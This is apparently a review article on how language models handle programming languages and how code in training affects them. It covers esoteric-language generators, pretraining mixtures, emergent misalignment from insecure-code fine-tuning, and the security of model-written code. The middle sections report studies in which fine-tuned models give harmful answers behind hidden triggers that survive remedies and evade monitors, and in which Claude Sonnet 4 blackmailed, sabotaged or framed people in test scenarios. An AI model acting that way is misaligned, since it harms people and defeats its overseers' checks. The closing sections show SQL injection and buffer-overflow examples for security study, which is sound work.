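At the start of a program, `add(1, 0)` produces `>[-<+>]`, which contains the same loop as the example above with its steps in a different order. Calling `add(7, 2)` instead produces `>>>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]`. Python now does the counting instead of the agent. The agent can use `add` to build larger functions, such as one that prints a number in decimal, and use them in the next problem.

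The ban on generators, which cost Opus so many Brainfuck problems, hurt GPT-5.4 even more. Sharma and colleagues also had both agents write generators in JavaScript and Rust. The figures are Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| through Python | 64 | 79 |
| through JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| through Rust | 55 | 79 |
| directly | 27 | 29 |

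Generators account for more than half of the problems that each agent solved. They also caused large gains in Befunge-98. Any familiar language with variables and functions seems to work. JavaScript did about as well as Python for both agents, and Opus's lower score with Rust could be chance.

The team then tried to pass the method on to weaker agents. In one version, it instructed them to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them. In another, it also gave them a small library of such parts, taken mostly from Opus's sessions. The library could assign cells, do decimal arithmetic and print numbers, but contained no solutions to the problems.

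| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the library, Sonnet matched Opus's unaided score in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. Describing the idea to Sonnet had made almost no difference, so it must have lacked the ability to build the parts. But once it had them, the Brainfuck test became largely a test of writing Python with an unusual set of functions, which Sonnet could already do.

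### Mastery or a way round the language

An agent that can write Brainfuck only by generating it with Python hasn't mastered the language the way a programmer masters Java. It would struggle to repair a Brainfuck program someone else wrote by hand. The 24,500 characters Opus generated would be useless to a colleague who had to maintain them without the generator.

However, writing a correct generator requires knowing exactly what each command does. Compiler writers know machine code this well, and hardly anyone would write a large program in it by hand. Generating code is the sensible way to use a language like Brainfuck. It matters less in languages where writing code directly is practical. Sharma and colleagues note that solutions in Whitespace and Shakespeare were often short or regular enough to write directly, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems in both languages.

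The agents also did better than the March models when they wrote Brainfuck by hand. GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems this way, and Opus solved 27. Only 20 of the problems are in the easiest level, so at least nine of GPT-5.4's solutions and at least seven of Opus's were to harder problems, on which every model in March had scored zero.

*EsoLang-Bench* had argued that a model which succeeds in an esoteric language must be reasoning, because there is too little code to memorise. By that standard, the June results overturn its conclusion for the strongest agents, since memorised Python solutions would not have been enough to produce working decimal arithmetic in Brainfuck. But the standard is too lenient, because the agents did much of the work in a language they knew well. The March models had to do all the work in the esoteric language, with at most a few corrections, which probably explains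 much of why the two sets of results led to different conclusions.

Prior training may also have helped, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the languages were new to the agents. Programmers have been publishing tools that translate other languages into Brainfuck for years, so the agents may have known that such tools were possible, but they still had to write and debug their own.

### New languages made for ordinary work

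Gleam and MoonBit are readable languages for ordinary software, so testing models in them avoids the problem of deliberate difficulty. Their first stable versions appeared in 2024. Giagnorio and colleagues translated three sets of programming tasks into both languages and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models. None of the models could run the code they wrote. On the hardest set, the models solved 59–89% of the tasks in Python and Java, 27–84% in five low-resource languages, and about 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

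Unfamiliarity alone can therefore reduce a model's score to nearly zero when it answers without practice. On the two easier sets, scores in the new languages reached 20%, partly because some answers look the same in many languages. For example, `return l * l * l;` correctly gives the volume of a cube in both MoonBit and Java.

Gleam and MoonBit do have some public code, and the team used it to help the models in several ways. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder, with 32 billion parameters, on the hardest tasks:

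| Help | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| five similar functions in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| extracts from the documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| fine-tuning on documented functions | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| further pretraining of the base model | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| further pretraining, with instruction tuning added back | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Further pretraining probably beat fine-tuning because it could use more of the data. Pretraining could use whole files and manuals, while fine-tuning needed functions with descriptions. Gleam had 28.3 million tokens for pretraining but only 3.6 million for fine-tuning, and MoonBit had 13.7 million and 0.5 million.

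These are tiny amounts of code. The first Codex trained on several thousand times as much Python and solved under a third of much easier problems. A model couldn't learn to program from 14 million tokens of MoonBit, so most of the skill behind its 32.6% score must have come from other languages. The new code seems to have supplied mainly the syntax and libraries. After further pretraining, fewer than a fifth of the remaining failures were syntax errors. MoonBit's better result, on half the data, may be partly due to its resemblance to Rust. Its designers also meant it to be easy for AI models to use.

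### A short guide or more training

FORM is a language with a similar shortage of code. Particle physicists have used it since the 1980s for algebra with millions of terms, but few other people need it. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) gave models one attempt at each task. Without documentation, no model wrote a program that ran for any of 100 open-ended tasks. But three large models each solved between 7 and 9 of the 22 tasks in another set, which relied less on FORM's peculiarities, so they knew at least a little FORM.

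A two-page syntax guide (6,000 characters) made a large difference. With it, GLM-5.2, a 756-billion-parameter model, produced exactly the right output on 75.5% of 664 fully specified tasks. Chargeishvili also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,633 examples, a mix of programs that ran in FORM and questions about the language, which took 35 minutes on one chip. The resulting model scored 97.7% on the same tasks without the guide.

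The small model's lead depends on how similar the test is to its training. The same process generated the training programs and the 664 test tasks. On 41 tasks from an independent FORM tutorial, the fine-tuned model solved six and GLM-5.2 with the guide solved nine, a difference that could easily be chance. The fairest comparison between a guide and training uses the same model, Qwen3-8B, for both. On the 100 open-ended tasks, 0% of its programs ran with neither, 34% ran with the guide, and 83% ran after fine-tuning. Most of those programs did not reproduce the reference output, although the instructions were often too vague to determine a single correct answer.

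### Learning from a manual and a compiler

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models in Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024. The models work as a programmer new to the language would, by reading the manual, trying things out and correcting mistakes. The agent can browse the manual's contents, search it by meaning, look up a type, run any code and submit a solution to a set of public tests. It has 15 turns per problem, and the score comes from separate hidden tests.

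The team translated 155 HumanEval problems into Cangjie by hand. The table compares the agent with two simpler methods:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no help | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| up to five searches of the manual | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| manual, running code and public tests | 63.2% | 73.5% | 81.9% |

Each column uses the same model throughout, so the results are clear evidence of in-session adaptation. Qwen3-Max went from solving one problem in thirteen to nearly three in four with no change to its weights. It also wrote Cangjie directly, which is a more convincing sign of learning a language than using Python to generate Brainfuck.

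Reading and practice both mattered. When the team removed the tools for running and submitting code, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, and removing the search tool had the same effect. Some of the 20 points gained from running and submitting code may come from ordinary debugging rather than learning Cangjie, because an agent that can test its answer and try again would also do better in a familiar language.

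Claude came out more than a year after Cangjie, and its score of 45.2% without help suggests that it had already seen some of the language. New languages are difficult to use as a lasting test because they don't stay unfamiliar to models.

Shen and colleagues argue that adaptation of this kind works better than fine-tuning when data is extremely scarce. Their agents beat a specialised Cangjie model, which solved 34.8% of the problems, but that model has only 6.7 billion parameters, while the agents ran on some of the largest models available. On a second task, translating Java into Cangjie, a specialised system built on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.2%, close to the DeepSeek agent's 64.2%. A fair test would compare two versions of the same model, one given further training and the other given a manual and compiler.

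Giagnorio and colleagues studied new languages mainly because many companies have their own languages that never appear on GitHub. The public languages used in their place may be easier, because Gleam, FORM and Cangjie all have published manuals and working compilers or interpreters, and the researchers supplied tests. An internal language may have an outdated manual and hardly any tests, and in Cangjie, removing either the manual or the tests lowered Qwen3-Max's score by about 20 points. An agent could partly make up for this by reading the company's existing programs, which neither the Cangjie agent nor the models in the FORM comparison could do.

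## What training on code changes outside programming

Researchers have also tested code-trained models on tasks other than programming, such as arithmetic, trivia and ethical questions. OpenAI has merged its coding models into its general ones, so any side effects of training on code now reach people who never write a program. Some of these effects involve a model's abilities and others its behaviour.

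### How much code to put into pretraining

Developers have long suspected that training on code makes a model better at reasoning in general. Comparing existing models can't settle this, because they differ in size and total training data as well as in how much of that data is code. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models of their own, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters, for *To Code, or Not to Code?*, first released in 2024.

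In one series, six of the smaller models were each trained on 200 billion tokens with a different share of code. The reasoning tests were 11 sets of questions in English, and the knowledge tests were trivia questions. The changes below are percentages of the score of the model trained without code, so a gain of 3.4% would raise a score of 50% to 51.7%.

| Share of code | Reasoning in English | World knowledge |
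|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | no clear loss | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The loss of knowledge is unsurprising, since programs contain few facts about the world and here they replaced text that contained many.

With 400 billion training tokens in total, a model that spent the first half on code and the second half mostly on text beat a text-only model by 8.8% in reasoning, but the reported comparisons imply that it was about 14% worse in knowledge. A model that started with equal parts of code and text gained 8.2% in reasoning and 4.1% in knowledge. This result is the main support for the study's claim that code helps far beyond programming.

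Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text. They trained two series of models with 374 million parameters. In the first, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens, so adding code meant removing text. In the second, every model trained on 132 billion tokens of text, and any code was added to that total.

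Code improved arithmetic in both designs. It also helped models turn a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that identifies who ate what. But models trained on more code were worse at rewriting active sentences as passive ones and at answering simple factual questions, such as how many legs a horse has. These losses appeared even when no text had been removed, so displaced text can't fully explain them. Petty and colleagues suspect that models learn less about how language works when ordinary language makes up a smaller share of their training data.

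Such trade-offs may shrink in larger models. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources. In the smaller models, a mixture that improved performance on one benchmark often worsened it on others of the same kind, whereas in the larger models performance on such benchmarks tended to improve together. Two sizes don't establish a trend, but the difference between them is a reason not to apply results from a 374-million-parameter model directly to current models.

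### Programs without the text around them

Much of the "code" in these experiments wasn't purely code. Aryabumi and colleagues included Markdown and HTML, which mostly format text. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition for a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, counting only standalone programs without comments or explanations as pure code. They put notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other mixtures of code and prose in a separate category, which they kept in every run.

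They then compared models trained with and without pure code, using the same total number of tokens. As expected, pure code improved programming. It also lowered maths scores by 14.4% on average, with much larger losses on the harder tests:

| Maths test | Effect of including pure code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | +0.4% |
| MathBench | −10.2% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% |
| MATH, contest problems | −22.6% |
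| OlympiadBench | −47.2% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.5% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that executable code doesn't improve reasoning in general, and that the gains in earlier studies came partly from text mixed with code. Aryabumi and colleagues' results only partly support this. When they replaced 15% of a code-only model's data with notebooks, forum threads and GitHub issues, its reasoning improved by 6.3%. But replacing 10% with verified Python problems improved it by 9%, more than any of the mixed material did.

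Code may also have lowered maths scores simply by displacing maths data. When the team removed pure code, they replaced it with more of everything else, including maths. If code had made up 20% of the corpus, the model without it would have trained on 25% more maths. The experiment therefore shows that a developer with a fixed training budget may do better at hard maths by using less code, but it doesn't show that code damages mathematical ability. In Petty and colleagues' second design, where code displaced nothing, arithmetic improved modestly as code increased, though arithmetic is much easier than olympiad problems.

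Zhao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text and used it to find the maths texts that looked most like code. They substituted these for some of the ordinary maths, keeping the total amount of maths the same. Maths scores rose by 17.6% overall and by 47.8% on OlympiadBench, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. This suggests that a code-like layout, with indented steps and explicit cases, helps a model learn to reason even when the text contains no code. However, the selected texts were also about five times as long as those in the standard MATH collection and contained more steps of derivation, so the gain could have come from fuller worked solutions rather than their layout.

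Including maths in pretraining raised scores on programming contest problems, by 37.1% on Codeforces and 11.3% on LiveCodeBench. It lowered scores by 17.3% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a given program will do. A single "reasoning" score would hide most of this difference.

### Structure, content and the choice of language

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so researchers can change one feature of the code at a time. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 fine-tuning experiments on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini answer programming requests in ten languages and kept 120,000 examples. For comparison, they took the same number of examples without code from a general instruction dataset.

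One study compared four versions of each of 14 models: one without fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on code, one on ordinary language and one on an equal mixture of the two. A version trained on code or the mixture came first on 64% of the language tasks and 86% of the tasks in maths and code understanding. By chance, one of those two versions would come first half the time, so the result for language tasks is modest.

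The team then damaged the code by removing all the spaces and line breaks, replacing variable names with numbered placeholders, swapping keywords such as `if` for nonsense words, or adding misleading comments. They also converted programs into pseudocode, flowcharts and numbered steps in English. Damage to structure generally lowered scores more than changes to names and comments, especially in maths and programming. Code with misleading comments remained surprisingly useful. For tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real programs, but the numbered English steps usually did worst.

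A model doesn't need runnable code to get most of the benefit outside programming. The layout has to make the logic visible, and pseudocode does this about as well as Python. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' result for code-like maths texts, though the two studies looked at different stages of training.

Waheed and colleagues also trained a separate model on each of the ten programming languages. Python often came first on language tasks, perhaps because it is close to English. Diera and colleagues also saw signs of this closeness when they compared internal representations. Java and Rust were often among the best for maths. Waheed and colleagues suggest that the more explicit structure of these two languages helps, but the differences between languages were small.

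Training on all ten languages improved code writing more than training on any one of them, which the team takes as evidence that variety helps. But each single-language set had about 12,000 examples and the combined set had 120,000, so the advantage could come entirely from ten times as much data. A fair test would have limited the combined set to 12,000 examples, with 1,200 from each language.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How code helps different tasks?*, fine-tuned six general models of 3 to 9 billion parameters only on 1,706 short Python programs, divided equally among ten kinds, such as sorting, string handling and dynamic programming. The average score on five question-answering tests, in subjects such as science, finance and law, rose in all six models, by 0.6 to 2.9 points. Maths scores rose in four models and programming scores in three. One Qwen model lost 6.5 points in programming,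 possibly because its original training in code was better than the new examples.

The gains in question answering may have little to do with code. Yu and colleagues did not train the same models on 1,706 examples of something else, so any short fine-tuning might have had the same effect, for instance by making answers easier to score. Two science tests also account for much of the gain. When the team trained on one kind of program at a time, all 60 resulting models had higher average scores, but only 45 did when the team excluded those two tests.

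The best kind of program to train on varied from model to model. On medium-difficulty maths, training on general utility code raised Llama 3.1's score by 7.6 points and lowered the smaller Llama 3.2's by 1.9. Dynamic programming code lowered Llama 3.1's score and raised Llama 3.2's. Without tests of statistical significance, it is hard to tell how much of this is a real difference between the models.

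### Reinforcement learning on code

Reinforcement learning on code could also improve a model's reasoning in other subjects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that a model already tuned to follow instructions improved on most tests outside programming after this training, but not on a number puzzle called Countdown. The base model, which had no instruction tuning, carried the rigid format of the code data into its answers to other questions, and the scoring program sometimes couldn't find the answer. Some of its apparent loss therefore came from how it presented answers rather than from worse reasoning.

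*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares the effects of reinforcement learning across six subjects. Models improved substantially at maths, code and science when trained on other subjects, but improved at logic, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on those subjects themselves. The paper notes that these last three are rarer in pretraining data. If that is the reason, reinforcement learning in one subject mostly brings out skills a model already has in others, and does little where those skills are missing.

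Maths and code may also help each other because they call for similar reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) labels each step in models' written reasoning by type and compares how often each type occurs, using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence between maths and code was 0.18, only slightly above the average of about 0.15 between two sets of problems within either subject. Between code and knowledge-heavy questions, it was 0.69.

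These gains across subjects contrast with the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which failed to transfer what it learned in Python to Ruby. This may be partly because the models differ. It may also be because a maths answer doesn't require new syntax, as a Ruby program does.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 Python completions with security flaws. The user in these examples hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant gave no warning. Here is a line from one of them:

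```python
allowed_urls = re.compile(r"https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com")
```

The pattern is supposed to accept only addresses that belong to `mycompany.com`. But a plain dot matches any character, so the pattern also accepts `https://evilxmycompany.com`, which an attacker could register.

After this training, the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code-specialised model.

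Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, which did not cause the effect, so fine-tuning on Python, or fine-tuning in general, is not enough to produce it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats this comparison with two GPT and two Qwen models, the largest with 397 billion parameters. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 30 times. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four, so the effect is not limited to one company's models or to small ones.

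### What the teaching control shows about intent

In another control, the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, such as a lesson on security, and the assistant again supplied flawed code. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained on these examples.

The flawed code alone can't explain the harmful answers, because similar code had no such effect when the user had asked for it. The two sets of examples represented different conduct. Someone who secretly gives another person dangerous code is probably dishonest or malicious, unlike someone who provides it for a security class. Models learn from a great deal of human writing in which different kinds of malicious behaviour tend to occur together, so training on examples of secretly supplied dangerous code could make other malicious behaviour more likely. This doesn't require the model to have any intentions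 of its own.

A later experiment weakens the control. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested models trained on the teaching examples. When the questions mentioned an educational purpose, as the training prompts had, GPT-4.1 gave a significant number of harmful answers. The innocent reason in the training prompts had therefore not stopped the model from learning the harmful behaviour. It had mostly confined the behaviour to prompts that resembled the training data, and the original tests did not include such prompts.

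### Remedies that leave a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies and found the same pattern each time. The simplest is to mix the bad examples with good ones. They combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions, then asked the eight standard questions in two ways. One was the plain question. The other added an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training examples. These are the shares of harmful answers:

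| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, plain question | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, plain question | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have found almost nothing wrong, even in models trained on 90% insecure code. With the Python format, a fifth to two-fifths of the answers were harmful, and even models trained on only 5% insecure code gave some harmful answers.

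The cue doesn't have to involve code. The team also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisoned recipes gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not fall, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

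Another remedy is to train the model on good examples afterwards. Models first trained on insecure code, then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, could still give harmful answers when a question contained cues related to code.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a line to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating on a coding task is allowed. Anthropic has used it in training its production models. In the experiments, it removed harmful answers to ordinary questions, but the added line became a trigger for them. So did other instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. Using training examples that came from the model itself or included written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

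All three remedies also reduced harmful behaviour when the cues were present. Testing is difficult in practice because a developer may not know which examples in a huge dataset were bad, and so can't tell which cues to try. Flawed code is common in ordinary programming data, where it is usually diluted with good code, as in these mixtures. But most of those flaws are honest mistakes, and a dataset of accidental bugs may not have the same effect as one in which every example is insecure.

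### Closeness to the training data

Some researchers explain the change as a shift in persona, in which training on bad examples makes the model more likely to write as a malicious character would. Others have looked for a single direction in the model's activations that corresponds to misalignment, and report that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with similar directions.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, criticise both accounts and offer a simpler one, that a prompt is more likely to get a harmful answer the closer it is to the harmful training data. They tested 12 combinations of model and dataset, using insecure code and three sets of bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Before the harmful training, they recorded each model's activations for the training prompts and for 822 new ones. The distance of a new prompt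 was

distance = 1 − cos(prompt, average of the training prompts)

where cos is the cosine similarity used earlier to compare programs. After the harmful training, another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for evil.

The average rank correlation between distance and rating was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get worse answers. This is strong for a measurement taken before training, but it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The team averaged the ratings within bins of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, although many other layers showed it too.

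The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as functions that return the advice as text, and insecure code as conversations about programming. With the same content, the code format led to 52.5% fewer harmful answers on average. Most test questions are conversational, so they resemble advice more than code. Insecure code may therefore be a relatively weak way to cause emergent misalignment, even though researchers discovered the effect with it.

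The researchers found no single direction common to all the harmful models. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its answers became more harmful. A monitor that checked only for the medical-advice direction could miss a model trained on insecure code.

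Li and colleagues' case against personas is less complete. They told models to play an evil character and found that the harmfulness of the answers did not depend on distance, whereas after harmful training it did. This shows that harmful training does not simply switch the model to an evil character in every conversation. The model may still learn a malicious persona that appears only in some contexts, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their triggers. Both studies agree on the main prediction, that asking for an answer as a Python string makes a question more like the insecure-code data and therefore more likely to get a harmful answer.

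### Good behaviour can spread too

Anthropic has tried to produce the opposite effect, in which training on a narrow set of good examples improves a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it in fictional situations where it acted as an agent and could get its way by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. These are the shares of cases in which it did so:

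| Added training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| similar dilemmas, with the harmful option refused | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar dilemmas, with reasons for refusing | about 30 million | about 3% |
| the same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that good behaviour spread. In the training examples, the model only advises users on ethical problems, while the test requires it to act using tools. Training on the advice data achieved the same result as training on the larger set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated audit.

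Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Without this revision, the share of harmful choices was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

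Training on dilemmas similar to the test was less useful than the table suggests, because it improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Models trained on the diluted insecure code likewise scored well on familiar questions but misbehaved elsewhere.

What a model learned earlier also affects how far its later training spreads. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on those documents. The effect of training on 6,000 insecure programs might likewise depend on what a model had already learned about why an assistant should write safe code,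 but that experiment did not test this.

The models in the insecure-code experiments started out well behaved, so they had far more room to get worse than to improve. The two lines of research also used different models, data and tests. Their results therefore don't show that bad behaviour spreads more easily than good.

### Do skill and behaviour spread in the same way?

The experiments suggest that the structure of code matters more than its content for reasoning, since Waheed and colleagues' models still benefited from programs with nonsensical comments. But content can be decisive for behaviour. Secure and insecure programs look almost the same, sometimes differing by only a backslash, yet only training on the insecure ones made models harmful in ordinary conversation.

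The format of the training examples still affects which prompts bring out a behaviour, as the Python-string cue shows, while their content may determine what the model learns to do. Format may also limit where a skill appears. The base model that learned from code had trouble showing its ability outside programming when it gave maths answers in an unsuitable format.

This comparison draws on separate studies, none of which measured both effects in the same models. The matched secure and insecure models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* would be good ones to test first. If both versions improved equally in maths but only one became harmful, that would be strong evidence that the two effects can occur separately. If the insecure version also lost reasoning ability, the harmful answers might be part of more general damage.

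The insecure-code experiments described here all used Betley and colleagues' Python data, so they don't show whether insecure Java or C would have the same effect, or whether a model trained on insecure Python would give harmful answers when asked to reply as a Java string. Models represent equivalent programs in different languages similarly, so the trigger could plausibly carry over. But similar representations did not ensure that skill transferred from Python to Ruby, and they might not ensure that behaviour transfers either.

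## Security of the code and the cyber risk of the models

Most benchmarks check whether a program gives the right results for ordinary inputs. Attackers send inputs that the programmer didn't expect, so a program can pass all its tests and still be easy to break into. Models now write working code in many languages, but that code is more secure in some languages than in others. Their programming skill can also help people, or agents acting on their own, break into other software.

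### GitHub Copilot in 2021

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested Copilot within weeks of its release. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, each of which could be completed in a way that introduced a known type of weakness, and requested up to 25 completions for each. They checked the results by hand and with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for insecure patterns. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable.

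In the main experiment, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable. But the team tested only five of its 18 types of weakness in both languages. Regrouping the published counts gives a different picture:

| Weaknesses | C programs vulnerable | Python programs vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| five types tested in both languages | 59% of 147 | 24% of 145 |
| types tested in one language only | 47% of 366 | 43% of 426 |
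| all | 50% of 513 | 38% of 571 |

Most of the error types tested only in C are memory errors, for which C is notorious. Yet Copilot made these errors only slightly more often than it made the errors tested only in Python. Most of the gap between the languages comes from the five types tested in both, such as running a system command that contains a user's text. This evidence is only suggestive, because those five types cover seven C tasks and eight Python tasks, and the tasks differed between the languages.

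The team also tried Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, which Copilot had seen much less of. Only 28% of the Verilog programs were vulnerable, but these tasks tested for hardware weaknesses, so the figure isn't comparable with the main experiment's. Copilot's unfamiliarity with Verilog was clearer from the number of distinct, valid programs it produced, about 11 per task against 20 in the main experiment. It often mixed in keywords from related languages. A user will notice code that doesn't compile sooner than a security flaw in working code.

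The security of Copilot's completions also depended on the surrounding code. In one Python task, 6 of 25 completions allowed an attacker to tamper with a database query. The count was 0 of 18 when the file already contained a safe query and 17 of 18 when it contained an unsafe one. Copilot could evidently write the safe version but tended to follow the style of the existing code. Adding a comment that someone had fixed this flaw increased the number of vulnerable completions to 12 of 25.

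### The same request in C and Python

Suppose a program has to look up a customer by a name that the user types in. A careless Python version might build the query like this:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
```

If someone types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the query. The condition is now true for every row, so the database returns all the customers. This is called injection, and JavaScript code that joins text the same way has the same flaw. Sending the name to the database separately from the query prevents it.

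Here is a careless C version:

```c
char query[64];
sprintf(query, "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '%s'", name);
```

The C version allows the same injection, but it also has a memory error. The fixed text takes up 35 characters and C adds one more to mark the end, which leaves room for a name of up to 28 characters. A longer name overwrites whatever is stored next to `query`. That may crash the program or, with a carefully chosen name, let an attacker take control of it. Python makes a string as long as it needs to be, so this mistake can't happen there.

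### Vulnerability rates in 2026

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, by Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed recent comparison of languages. They had 32 models from seven developers complete 119 short functions in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, 100 times each. The prompts didn't mention security. One set of tests checked that each program worked, and another attacked it with a malicious input.

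Their measure for comparing languages is

conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p

where p is the number of programs that work and b is the number that both work and withstand the attack. If 90 of 100 programs work and 60 of those are also secure, the rate is 30/90, or 33%. Programs that don't work are left out, so a model doesn't get a worse rate merely because it makes more ordinary mistakes in a language.

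C had the highest rate in 27 of the 32 models. On average, Go and C++ came next, followed by JavaScript and Python. C still had the highest rate when the researchers compared only the 15 weaknesses they tested in all five languages.

Memory errors don't explain this result. The researchers grouped the tasks on memory safety in C separately, and these had the lowest vulnerability rate for every model. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites earlier work in which models writing C often left out checks on the size of arrays and numbers. The two findings are compatible, because a tool that reads the code counts a missing check as a flaw, but the missing check may not matter for the particular input used in an attack. The newest OpenAI models also sometimes write code that reads past the end of an array, which GPT-4o never did in these tests.

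Two weaknesses occurred at rates close to the maximum in all five languages and nearly all models. In one, a program copies a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge log entries. In the other, failing to remove line breaks lets an attacker add to a web server's reply.

Newer models write safer code overall, but the improvement is uneven. With one attempt per task, 30% of GPT-4o's programs worked but were insecure, compared with 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's newest large model in the study, the figure was 28%, hardly better than for Gemini 1.5 Pro two years earlier. The share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94% between those two models, but the share that were also secure rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed. The tasks are public and older than most of the models, so some of the progress may come from memorised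 answers.

Specialising in code did not make Qwen more secure. Qwen 3 Coder was clearly the least secure of Alibaba's three large models on six of the 16 most troublesome weaknesses, and the general model that followed it did better on all six. But unlike the two general models, Qwen 3 Coder doesn't reason before it answers, which could also explain the difference.

### Hazards of the language and faults of the model

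A high rate in C could mean that C is dangerous or that models are bad at writing it securely. Santos de Moura and colleagues read samples of the code to see what had gone wrong, and in the clearest cases the cause was the library:

| Task | Vulnerable, by language | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| checking the signature on a login token | Go 73%, C 71%, Python 4% | the Python library won't run until the programmer names the permitted algorithm |
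| loading a file in the YAML data format | Python 80%, JavaScript 0% | the Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, while the JavaScript loader is safe by default |

Python is the safest language in the first row and the most dangerous in the second, so no single ranking of languages by safety fits both. The models were able to load YAML safely. About one Python program in five used the safe loader, and all of those withstood the attack. But the models mostly used whatever the prompt provided, as Copilot had done with database queries in 2021.

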